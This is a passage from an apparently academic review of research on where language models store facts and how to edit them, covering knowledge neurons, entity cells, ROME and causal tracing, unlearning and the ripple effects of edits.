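The researchers then tried to edit facts. They first dropped any neuron shared by at least a tenth of the facts with the same relation. For each remaining neuron, they took the vector it writes, subtracted BERT's vector for the old answer and added eight times BERT's vector for the new one. The edit changed BERT's answer in 48.5 per cent of cases, but it produced the intended answer in only 34.4 per cent and a third answer in about 14 per cent. The same edit to random neurons never produced the intended answer, so the chosen neurons clearly matter, but about two-thirds of the edits failed on efficacy, the easiest of the five tests.

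Erasing a whole relation worked better. The researchers took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts about places of birth and zeroed the vectors those neurons write. BERT's perplexity on places of birth roughly doubled, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1 per cent. Doing the same for places of work raised perplexity by 141 per cent on that relation and by 10 per cent on others. This is useful to someone who wants a model to stop giving out birthplaces, but it is a poor way to edit a single fact because it affects everyone's birthplace.

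### The same method finds grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same scoring method to grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, one neuron scored highly for both *this* and *that*, and another for both *these* and *those*. So the method localised grammatical number to two neurons, at least as neatly as it had localised facts about capital cities.

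Suppressing either neuron shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words but rarely changed which form was more probable. Niu and colleagues also found that the neurons the method selects respond to superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. They conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

That conclusion is stronger than the grammatical result alone can support. A model has to store its grammar somewhere, and finding it in MLP neurons doesn't show that facts are elsewhere. But the result does undermine the inference from "this method selected the neuron" to "the neuron stores a fact". The score measures how much a neuron helps to produce a particular word, and a neuron could help to produce *Dublin* either because it is specific to Ireland's capital or because *Dublin* often follows *Ireland*.

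Niu and colleagues propose two checks that test an edited fact by asking about it in another way. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit adds that a dentist treats toothache, the model's answers should also reflect that a dentist treats tooth pain. The editing methods they tested did badly on both checks, as one would expect if the edits had changed associations between particular words rather than the fact itself.

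### When removing the neurons helps

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested knowledge neurons in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. He scored the 3,072 neurons of its last MLP block on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. Setting these to zero made the right answer more likely on 17 of the 20 prompts, when it should have made it less likely. The right answer became less likely on one prompt, and its probability hardly changed on the other two. On average, the probability rose by 8 percentage points.

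Eight neurons were also in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was *Paris* or *Jupiter*. Balogh argues that they route information rather than store it. Many of them push the prediction towards common words such as *the* and *in*, which are usually safe guesses but get in the way when the answer is a fact. On a prompt about what astronauts landed on in 1969, the model already favoured *moon* before the last MLP block. Some neurons in that block then pushed the prediction towards *the*, and the rest brought it back to *moon*.

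This seems to conflict with the meaning of the score, since switching off a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability of the right answer. The neurons may interact, so that removing 20 at once has a different effect from removing each alone, or the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores. In either case, a high rank didn't make a neuron a good target for suppressing the fact.

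In another test, Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. None of the five attempts transferred the capital. Five attempts are very few, and a method that worked 40 per cent of the time would still fail all five times about 8 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is better evidence than the number of failures, because the probability of the copied capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

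All of this evidence comes from one layer of one small model, the last MLP block of GPT-2. If GPT-2 retrieves facts in its middle layers, that block is the wrong place to look for them. Balogh cites earlier work in which middle layers do promote the right answers, and he leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

BERT may be different, because facts about capitals and facts about birthplaces shared almost none of its knowledge neurons. If most of those neurons mattered on every prompt, the two kinds of fact would share many of them. Checking several wordings of a fact would not have removed such neurons, since they pass the check for every fact. The two results are therefore compatible, but anyone using attribution scores in a new model should first check whether the same neurons appear for unrelated facts.

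### Cells for people and places

A knowledge neuron is supposed to serve a single fact, such as one about Ireland. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that serve everything a model knows about one person, place or film. They call these entity cells, by analogy with grandmother cells. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with more than half a million MLP neurons, and from 200 popular entities such as Barack Obama, Tokyo and *Toy Story*.

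To find an entity's cell, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as *z*, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, measured in standard deviations. Then they ranked the neurons by a stability score:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

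A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the name, whatever the question in the prompt. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

The score has two weaknesses. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and with two values the standard deviation can be tiny by chance. A neuron with *z* values of 6 and 5 gets a score of about 60, while one with values of 1.01 and 1.00 gets about 200, although it barely responds to the name. The score also doesn't compare the entity with similar ones, so a neuron that responded equally to every American president could rank first for Obama. The score therefore measures how consistently a neuron responds to an entity, and later tests have to show whether the neuron is selective for it.

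In 99 per cent of cases, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues interpret this as showing where the model identifies an entity. The score probably contributes to this pattern too, because in early layers the vector for a name contains little information from the surrounding sentence, so any neuron that takes it as input will have similar activations across prompts.

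#### Suppressing a cell

The researchers tested each candidate cell by multiplying its activation by factors from 1, which changes nothing, down to −3. They measured the model's recall on a scale where 1 is normal and its answers about unfamiliar names set the lower end. With Obama's cell at −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model still completed the prompts fluently.

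Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a similar test, which required a substantial loss for the entity without general damage to the model. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48) than for locations (56 of 82). The candidate cells for Abraham Lincoln and Michael Jackson passed, while those for George Washington and Mark Twain failed.

Yona and colleagues call the cells that passed the test necessary for recall, but multiplying a cell's activation by −3 is a much larger change than removing the cell. If a cell normally adds *w* to the residual stream, switching it off takes away *w*. Multiplying its activation by −3 makes it add −3*w* instead, a change of 4*w*, which is four times as large.

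This matters if the model has spare copies of a unit. In the earlier example of two identical cat units that each add 3 to the evidence, switching one off left 3, which was still enough. Multiplying one unit's output by −3 would leave 3 − 9 = −6, and recognition would fail although the other unit still worked normally. So the test shows that changing the Obama cell can block recall of him, but not that the model depends on that cell.

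This may be enough for someone editing the model. A neuron that can override its copies is more convenient to edit than one that can't, provided that it affects only the model's behaviour concerning Obama.

#### Activating a cell without the name

The more surprising experiment used a question that names nobody, such as "Who is the spouse of X?" The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of X with an average over many entities, so that it represented a generic person or thing. Then they increased one neuron's activation to see whether the model would answer as if X were Obama.

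The researchers used two questions for each of the 131 entities whose cells had passed the suppression test, 262 in all. With the real name in the question, the model put the right answer among its five most likely next tokens for 109 questions, and the reported results cover these. Activating the right cell recovered the answer in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for both the average representation alone and activating another entity's cell. Using the five best candidate cells instead of one helped with only one more entity.

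The contrast between 63.3 and 1.8 per cent is large, and it's difficult to explain unless the cell carries information about the particular entity. But the experiment made success easier in several ways. The researchers set the cell's activation to

*m* + α(*v* − *m*)

where *m* is its value in the average representation and *v* is its value when the name is present. At α = 1 the cell has its natural value. For each entity, they tried nine values of α up to 200 and reported the best. If *m* is 0.1 and *v* is 2.1, an α of 200 gives an activation of about 400, far outside anything the model normally produces. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

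An answer also counted as correct if its first token appeared in the top five. A cell that only made words associated with Obama more likely, such as *Michelle*, could pass this test without the model having worked out who X's spouse is. With two questions per entity, these explanations are hard to tell apart.

#### Other models

The same procedure was less successful outside Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, a neuron passes the activation test if activating it brings the right answer's probability to at least 30 per cent of its level when the name is present, and clearly beats the controls. These figures are based on up to five neurons per entity.

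| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, only 2.5 per cent of the entities passed both tests. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also impaired recall of the control entity, so the cells there seem less selective. Even Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, gave weaker results, and Yona and colleagues switched from Obama and Trump to London and Paris to get a clear example. They suggest that differences in training data might explain this. An editor therefore can't assume that a model has a usable cell for a given person, even a famous one, and has even less reason to expect one for obscure people, whom this study didn't cover.

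### Which Japan?

Entity cells generalize better than most selective units. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and variants of Obama's name lead to the same top cell. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also share a top cell, as do the forms of "Paris" in several writing systems. A cell in a patient's hippocampus showed similar invariance, firing to both Halle Berry's picture and her written name.

In the list of all 200 cells, Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same top cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Suppressing the cell shared by the two Japan entries to remove facts about the wartime empire would also impair the model's answers about modern Japan.

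In all three pairs, the names end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name. This suggests that some entity cells respond to a name's last word more than to the entity. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and a cell tied to a string of letters would not respond to Paris written in another script. But it is a reason to check an entity's cell against things with similar names, since comparing Troy with Helen of Troy is a much harder test than comparing Obama with Trump.

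The same problem arises when an entity's name is an ordinary word, as with the films *Cars*, *Frozen* and *Seven*, whose cells passed the suppression test. A prompt such as "The origin of Cars" hardly identifies the film, so the *Cars* cell may also be active in text about traffic. Using another film or person as the control would not reveal this.

### Several paths to one fact

The findings of Shone and Dunlap, whose work on the *John* neuron appeared in the previous section, seem to contradict the Obama result. In their tests, a model usually kept answering correctly about a fact until they had changed many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represented ideas related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running along several paths that a researcher can still interpret.

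Differences in method and model help reconcile the two findings. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off, while Yona and colleagues reversed and tripled a cell's activation, which can overwhelm copies of the information that would survive switching the cell off. The *John* neuron is in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where very few entity cells passed both of the earlier tests.

They may also describe different stages of recall. A neuron in an early layer could help establish that the text is about Obama, and many later neurons could then use that information to retrieve a spouse or a birthplace. Breaking one later path would leave the others intact, so the model would still answer correctly, but blocking the early stage would cut off all of them.

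A fact that a model recalls through interpretable neurons is easier for an editor to understand than one spread over thousands of obscure neurons, but it is not necessarily easier to change. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the score of *Northgate Bank* when someone asks where Mara Lindqvist works, and *Calder Rail* starts at 0. Rewriting one neuron to add 1 to *Calder Rail* instead leaves the scores at 4 to 1. The editor has to rewrite three to change the answer, and each rewrite will also affect the model's output on other inputs that activate that neuron. If one of the three represents banking and another represents Leeds, the edit will affect much more than answers about Mara.

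### Access point or store

A unit can be essential for recalling a fact without containing it. Such a unit is an access point, meaning that its activity lets the model reach knowledge held elsewhere. A store is the set of weights that determines what the knowledge is. A library's catalogue entry is like an access point. Without the entry, readers can't find the book, but the book is still on the shelf, and writing on the entry doesn't change the book's text.

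The evidence for entity cells fits an access point better. A cell writes the same vector *w* whichever question follows the name, and only its strength varies. That vector can't by itself give *Michelle* for one question and *Hawaii* for another, so other parts of the model have to combine it with the question. Yona and colleagues similarly describe the cells as anchors that give access to "distributed factual circuits". Still, *w* might partly hold some of the facts, for instance if it makes *Michelle* slightly more likely whatever the question, so the distinction is one of degree.

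Suppressing an access point makes the model behave as if it had forgotten a person. That could help a company that has to stop its model from discussing a private individual. But the facts may still be in the weights, and a question that describes the person without naming them might bring them back. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem in published models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

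The activation of the Obama neuron is a single number, and turning it up or down makes the model treat the text as more or less about Obama. Adjusting it can't change one attribute, such as who his spouse is, and leave the others as they were.

When Yona and colleagues tried to change Obama's spouse, they didn't use the cell's activation. They trained a new vector, with as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions, and added it at the position of Obama's name. The training had three aims:

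- raise the probability of the new spouse on four prompts about Obama's marriage
- preserve the answers to six other prompts, including his birthplace, party and vice president
- keep the vector small

The second aim is necessary because the vector is present whenever the name appears, whatever the question. Six prompts cover only a small part of a model's information about Obama, and the researchers present this as a single case to illustrate the method.

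Their edit was temporary, but the neuron could in principle be used to make it permanent. Suppose the neuron's activation is usually 5 when the text names Obama. Replacing its written vector *w* with *w* + **δ**/5, where **δ** is the trained vector, would then add **δ** on those occasions and nothing extra when the neuron is inactive. This would limit the change of spouse to text that activates the neuron. If a different wording produced an activation of only 3, the edit would add 60 per cent of **δ**, which might not be enough to change the answer. With a neuron like the one that responds to both Madrid and Atlético, the edit would affect both the city and the club.

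An edit of this kind would also depend on the name appearing in the prompt. If someone gave Mara Lindqvist's cell an extra vector that promotes *Calder Rail*, the model might answer correctly when asked where Mara works. But the question "Who works for Calder Rail?" doesn't contain her name, so her cell would probably be inactive and the edit would have no effect.

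## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Someone who can't find a single neuron for a fact might still find the layer that stores it and edit that layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) based the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts, then rewrote one matrix in that region.

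### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is *Seattle*:

1. In the clean run, the researchers leave the model alone and save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model then usually loses the answer.
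3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the model continues from there.

The effect of that state is the probability of *Seattle* in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In one example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, noise lowers the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.401, that state's effect would be 0.40, or about 43 per cent of the drop.

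Ablation tests whether a model can do without a part, while tracing tests whether restoring a part is enough to bring the answer back after the model has lost most of its information about the subject. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, so they can locate a region of the model but not a single neuron.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

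### The ROME edit

ROME changes the matrix *W*, whose columns are the vectors that each neuron in an MLP block writes to the block's output. The output on a token is *Wk*, where *k* is the vector of the neurons' activations. Meng and colleagues treat *k* as a key and *Wk* as the value stored under it. The key is a pattern across all the neurons in the block, so the way ROME targets a fact is closer to population coding than to a grandmother cell.

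To move Mara Lindqvist from Northgate Bank to Calder Rail, an editor would first find her key by averaging the block's activations at the last token of her name, with various short random texts in front of it. The next step is to search for a value *v*, an output that makes the model answer "Calder Rail". The search penalises outputs that change how the model continues "Mara Lindqvist is a", so that she remains the same sort of thing. The editor then replaces *W* with

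*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *Wk* is what the block writes for Mara now, and *v* − *Wk* is the change the editor wants in it.
- *C* records how strongly neurons are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, gives less weight to patterns that are common in ordinary text.
- Λ is the wanted change, divided by a single number that makes the sizes come out right.
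- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row is a whole matrix, and "rank-one" means that every column of this matrix is a multiple of Λ.

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*, as intended.

Suppose a block has only two neurons, with activations of 2 and 1 for Mara, and the wanted change is *d*. If *C* weights the neurons equally, ROME adds 0.4*d* to the first written vector and 0.2*d* to the second, so the total change is 2 × 0.4*d* + 1 × 0.2*d* = *d*. If instead the second neuron's average squared activation in ordinary text is four times the first's, and *C* records no link between them, the additions are about 0.47*d* and 0.06*d*. ROME therefore puts more of the change on neurons that are usually less active, which limits the edit's effect on other keys but does not remove it.

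Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one almost every time on the original prompt and 96.4 per cent of the time on rewordings. For similar subjects, it preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Editing through knowledge neurons made the model prefer the new answer on only 28.7 per cent of the original prompts, compared with 22.2 per cent with no edit.

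The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where they had found the largest effects by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### Comparing the two fact by fact

A match between two averages doesn't show that tracing helps with any particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

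They edited each fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest increase possible. Raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, would score 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

The size of a layer's tracing effect for a fact barely predicted how well editing the fact at that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

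These numbers are less decisive than they look because the scores were very high. ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 per cent may therefore reflect the fact that the last layer is a bad place to edit. And if nearly every edit at layer 6 succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict.

But a harder measure gave a similar result. On reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation in ROME's success. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added only 2.4 percentage points. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

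Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, which looks for the true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and making the model repeat the answer it gave under noise. For erasing, where knowing the storage site should be especially useful, tracing explained at most 0.3 percentage points more than the choice of layer.

The task most similar to tracing was one they called fact forcing. They added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, tracing now explained about 3 percentage points more. Even here, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose one. Fact forcing was the only task where tracing helped a little, and it has little practical use.

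### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so one layer can outweigh what others contribute. Suppose that when someone asks where Mara works, the MLP blocks in layers 15 to 19 each add 1 to the score of *Northgate Bank*, for a total of 5. An edit in layer 6 that adds 8 to the score of *Calder Rail* changes the answer, provided later layers don't cancel it. The edit works even though layer 6 stored nothing about her employer beforehand and layers 15 to 19 still store the old answer.

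Hase and colleagues suggest as an explanation that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages the model badly. Yet Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If that's right, a successful edit in one of those layers shows that the layer can store the fact, not that it did before the edit.

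ROME's algebra doesn't depend on what the matrix stored before, either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can be treated as a store of keys and values, and applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The formula will make any of these matrices return *v* for *k*, but whether the model then gives the new answer depends on how much the matrix's output influences later computation.

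Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give an example in which an edited fact leaves different traces from an original one. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into word scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last. For Elon Musk's birthplace, the first token hinting at South Africa, *Cape*, entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, *Germany* already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact where it was stored, the new one should have appeared at about the same depth, so in this one example the edit looks more like an override.

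The strongest evidence that an edit can work in many places comes from editing a behaviour rather than a stored fact. Earlier researchers made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding vectors at 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, as one might choose a selective neuron. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated this and found that the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most people would conclude from this that the chosen heads were special.

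Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit at the chosen heads now worked about as well as one that could use every head, but edits at random sets often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the edit that could use every head, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The original contrast between chosen and random heads had come largely from using a weak edit.

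The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection with truth. But an editor who had tried only one of the five successful heads could easily have concluded that it was specialized for truthfulness.

### Would a better map help?

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that tracing may be a poor way to locate facts. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. They tried only a few facts, but if this is typical, a trace from a single prompt is a noisy measurement. That noise would weaken the correlation between tracing results and edit success, even if editing did work better where the fact is stored.

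Switching from tracing to a similar method may not help. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Tracing, switching off MLP blocks and a gradient-based method ranked the layers' importance similarly, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more. In one model, LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In the other, Dream, editing worked well across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. These correlations compare layers, so even where the correlation is high, tracing could still be a poor guide to the best layer for each fact.

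In a more substantial reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that tracing and similar methods favour components with a large effect on the final answer. Many of those components may only convert a fact the model has already recalled into the required format. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the residual stream.

For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest, then fine-tuned only those layers to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained the same number of weights at sites chosen by tracing or at random. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

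When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format, accuracy on the new sport was more than 40 per cent higher with edits at the lookup layers than with edits at other sites. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at traced sites recovered up to 63 per cent of the old answers, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited at the lookup layers. The classifiers could still identify the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited at traced sites.

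Hase and colleagues tested edits on the original prompt and on rewordings of it, but not with multiple-choice questions or after retraining. Multiple-choice questions are a harder test of whether an edit generalises, and retraining tests whether it lasts. Where the edit is made may matter little for getting the model to give the new answer once, but much more for these two tests.

The advantage of editing the lookup layers has limits. When Guo and colleagues edited a model to say that every player of one sport plays golf, the edits worked about equally well at most sites. On the more varied CounterFact facts, editing the lookup layers still gave the most robust results, but retraining brought back very little of the original knowledge whichever site they had edited. The evidence that the choice of site affects durability therefore comes from one dataset with three possible answers. Their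 results also agree with those of Hase and colleagues on tracing, since edits at traced sites were often no better than training the whole model.

#### Facts in known locations

With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether a localisation method is right. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance where a model would store certain facts. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights.

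They then tried to remove some of the details with three existing methods and with an "oracle", a simple method that they told which weights to change. They scored how precisely each method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above chance, and the oracle scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle did.

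The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further on other people's details and questioned them again. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so where it edited may not explain the whole difference. The right weights were scattered at random through the model, so even knowing all of them would not identify a single selective unit to edit.

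Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar design in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They put synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B through either its original weights or an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Their localisation score identified where a fact was stored almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale). They then tried to remove each of 36 facts by editing either the original weights or the adapter. Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of them, so the storage site was the better place to edit for only 17.

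If each place held about half the facts, we would expect roughly 17 out of 36 when one place is easier to change regardless of what it contains. Hase and colleagues had found a similar pattern with layers, as a layer's general suitability for editing mattered far more than whether the fact seemed to be there. Qian and colleagues judged success by how much the model forgot and how little else it lost. They did not try to recover the facts, the test on which the oracle had its clearest advantage.

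### Behaviours other than facts

Someone editing a model may want to change a rule or a skill instead of a fact. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of material, with adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of its layers or in all of them. They measured whether the model learned the material, applied it to new cases, and avoided applying it where it wasn't relevant. These measures roughly correspond to efficacy, generality and locality.

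The table compares a well-performing quarter for each kind of learning with adapters in every layer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the model learned | Quarter | Learned | Transferred | Learned, all layers | Transferred, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words for known concepts | Early | 97.2 | 40.6 | 99.7 | 84.9 |
| New facts | Late | 52.1 | 63.1 | 89.6 | 82.0 |
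| Rules about when to act | Middle | 88.0 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Causes and effects | Middle | 98.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |
| Procedures | Middle | 75.6 | 62.4 | 82.7 | 68.7 |

No region was best overall, and sometimes none was best even for a single kind of learning. For rules, changing the late layers worked slightly better for teaching the action (93.1 per cent), but changing the middle layers was 21.6 percentage points better for teaching the model to hold back when the rule didn't apply. For new words, restricting the change to early layers raised the score for holding back from 39.7 to 68.0 per cent but made transfer much worse. An editor would therefore have to decide which of the five tests matters most before choosing where to edit.

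Facts transferred better from late layers than from early ones in all five models the researchers tried, whereas ROME works well in early-to-middle layers. These results are compatible because ROME overwrites a known fact at the subject's name, while the adapters taught new facts through ordinary training. They suggest that the best site depends on the editing method as well as the target.

Differences between models explained more of the variation in these patterns (34.2 per cent) than differences between kinds of learning (25.0 per cent). A map made for one model may therefore mislead someone editing another. Ramnauth and Scassellati also caution against treating these regions as separate modules. They measured where a model can learn something, not where it already stores it.

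Judgement may be harder to edit than any of these. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as each of nine experts had. They compared fine-tuning with AlphaEdit, a method derived from ROME and designed to disturb less of a model's other knowledge. AlphaEdit matched more of the scores exactly for five experts, but by less than 5 percentage points each time. Fine-tuning matched more for the other four, and for one of them it matched 45.9 per cent, against 20.3 per cent for AlphaEdit.

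Giving AlphaEdit the experts' stated criteria lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues conclude that such judgement is often not localised and stable enough to edit, or only partly so. Their experiment can't separate a lack of localisation from a lack of stability, since experts sometimes change their minds and may not be able to explain how they score. They also didn't test where the model stores the judgement. A method built for facts could fail on a behaviour that is stored in one place, just as the truthfulness edits succeeded at heads that nobody had any reason to choose.

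## Do the consequences of an edited fact change with it?

When Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, he also changed leagues and moved to another country. A language model edited to name his new team should also give new answers about his league and country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called such changes ripple effects. The propagation test checks for them. After an edit that changes Mara Lindqvist's employer to Calder Rail, the model should also place her office in York.

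Some edits have far more consequences than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many other facts, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would change very few.

### Six tests for each edit

RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built, tests each edit in six ways. Suppose an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

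| Test | Example question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's is now among them |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince founded it) | Carminowe is now among them |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
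| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The researchers tested ROME, its successor MEMIT, and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. The models had 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and are all long out of date. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had the knowledge to answer, so that they would not mistake ignorance for an edit's failure to propagate.

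Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 per cent. Accuracy on aliases was high, at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged only 26.5 per cent on logical generalization and about 38 per cent on each of the two compositionality tests. MEND did better on logical generalization (39.1 per cent) but much worse on compositionality (17.0 and 13.6 per cent).

The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With LLaMA-7B, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RippleCOT*, added worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. They tested this on MQuAKE, whose questions chain two to four facts, and counted a case as correct if the model answered any of three similar questions correctly. Vicuna-7B scored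 87.3 per cent with their method and 12.2 per cent after ROME edits. So these models could work out many consequences of a fact in the prompt that they missed when the same fact was edited into their weights.

Here "ripple effect" keeps its original meaning, the changes that ought to follow from an edit. Some papers use it to mean almost the opposite, so a small ripple effect is a success in their terms but a failure in the original sense. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the damage an edit does to other facts, which a good method should eliminate. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) likewise tracks the "propagation" of errors, which it finds up to five links away from the updated fact.

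### Edits spread along shared weights

Why does an edit reach some related facts and miss others? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the answer in the weights. The gradient of a fact lists how fast the probability of its answer changes as each weight changes. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts:

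GradSim = cos(∇*P*(*a*₁ | *q*₁), ∇*P*(*a*₂ | *q*₂))

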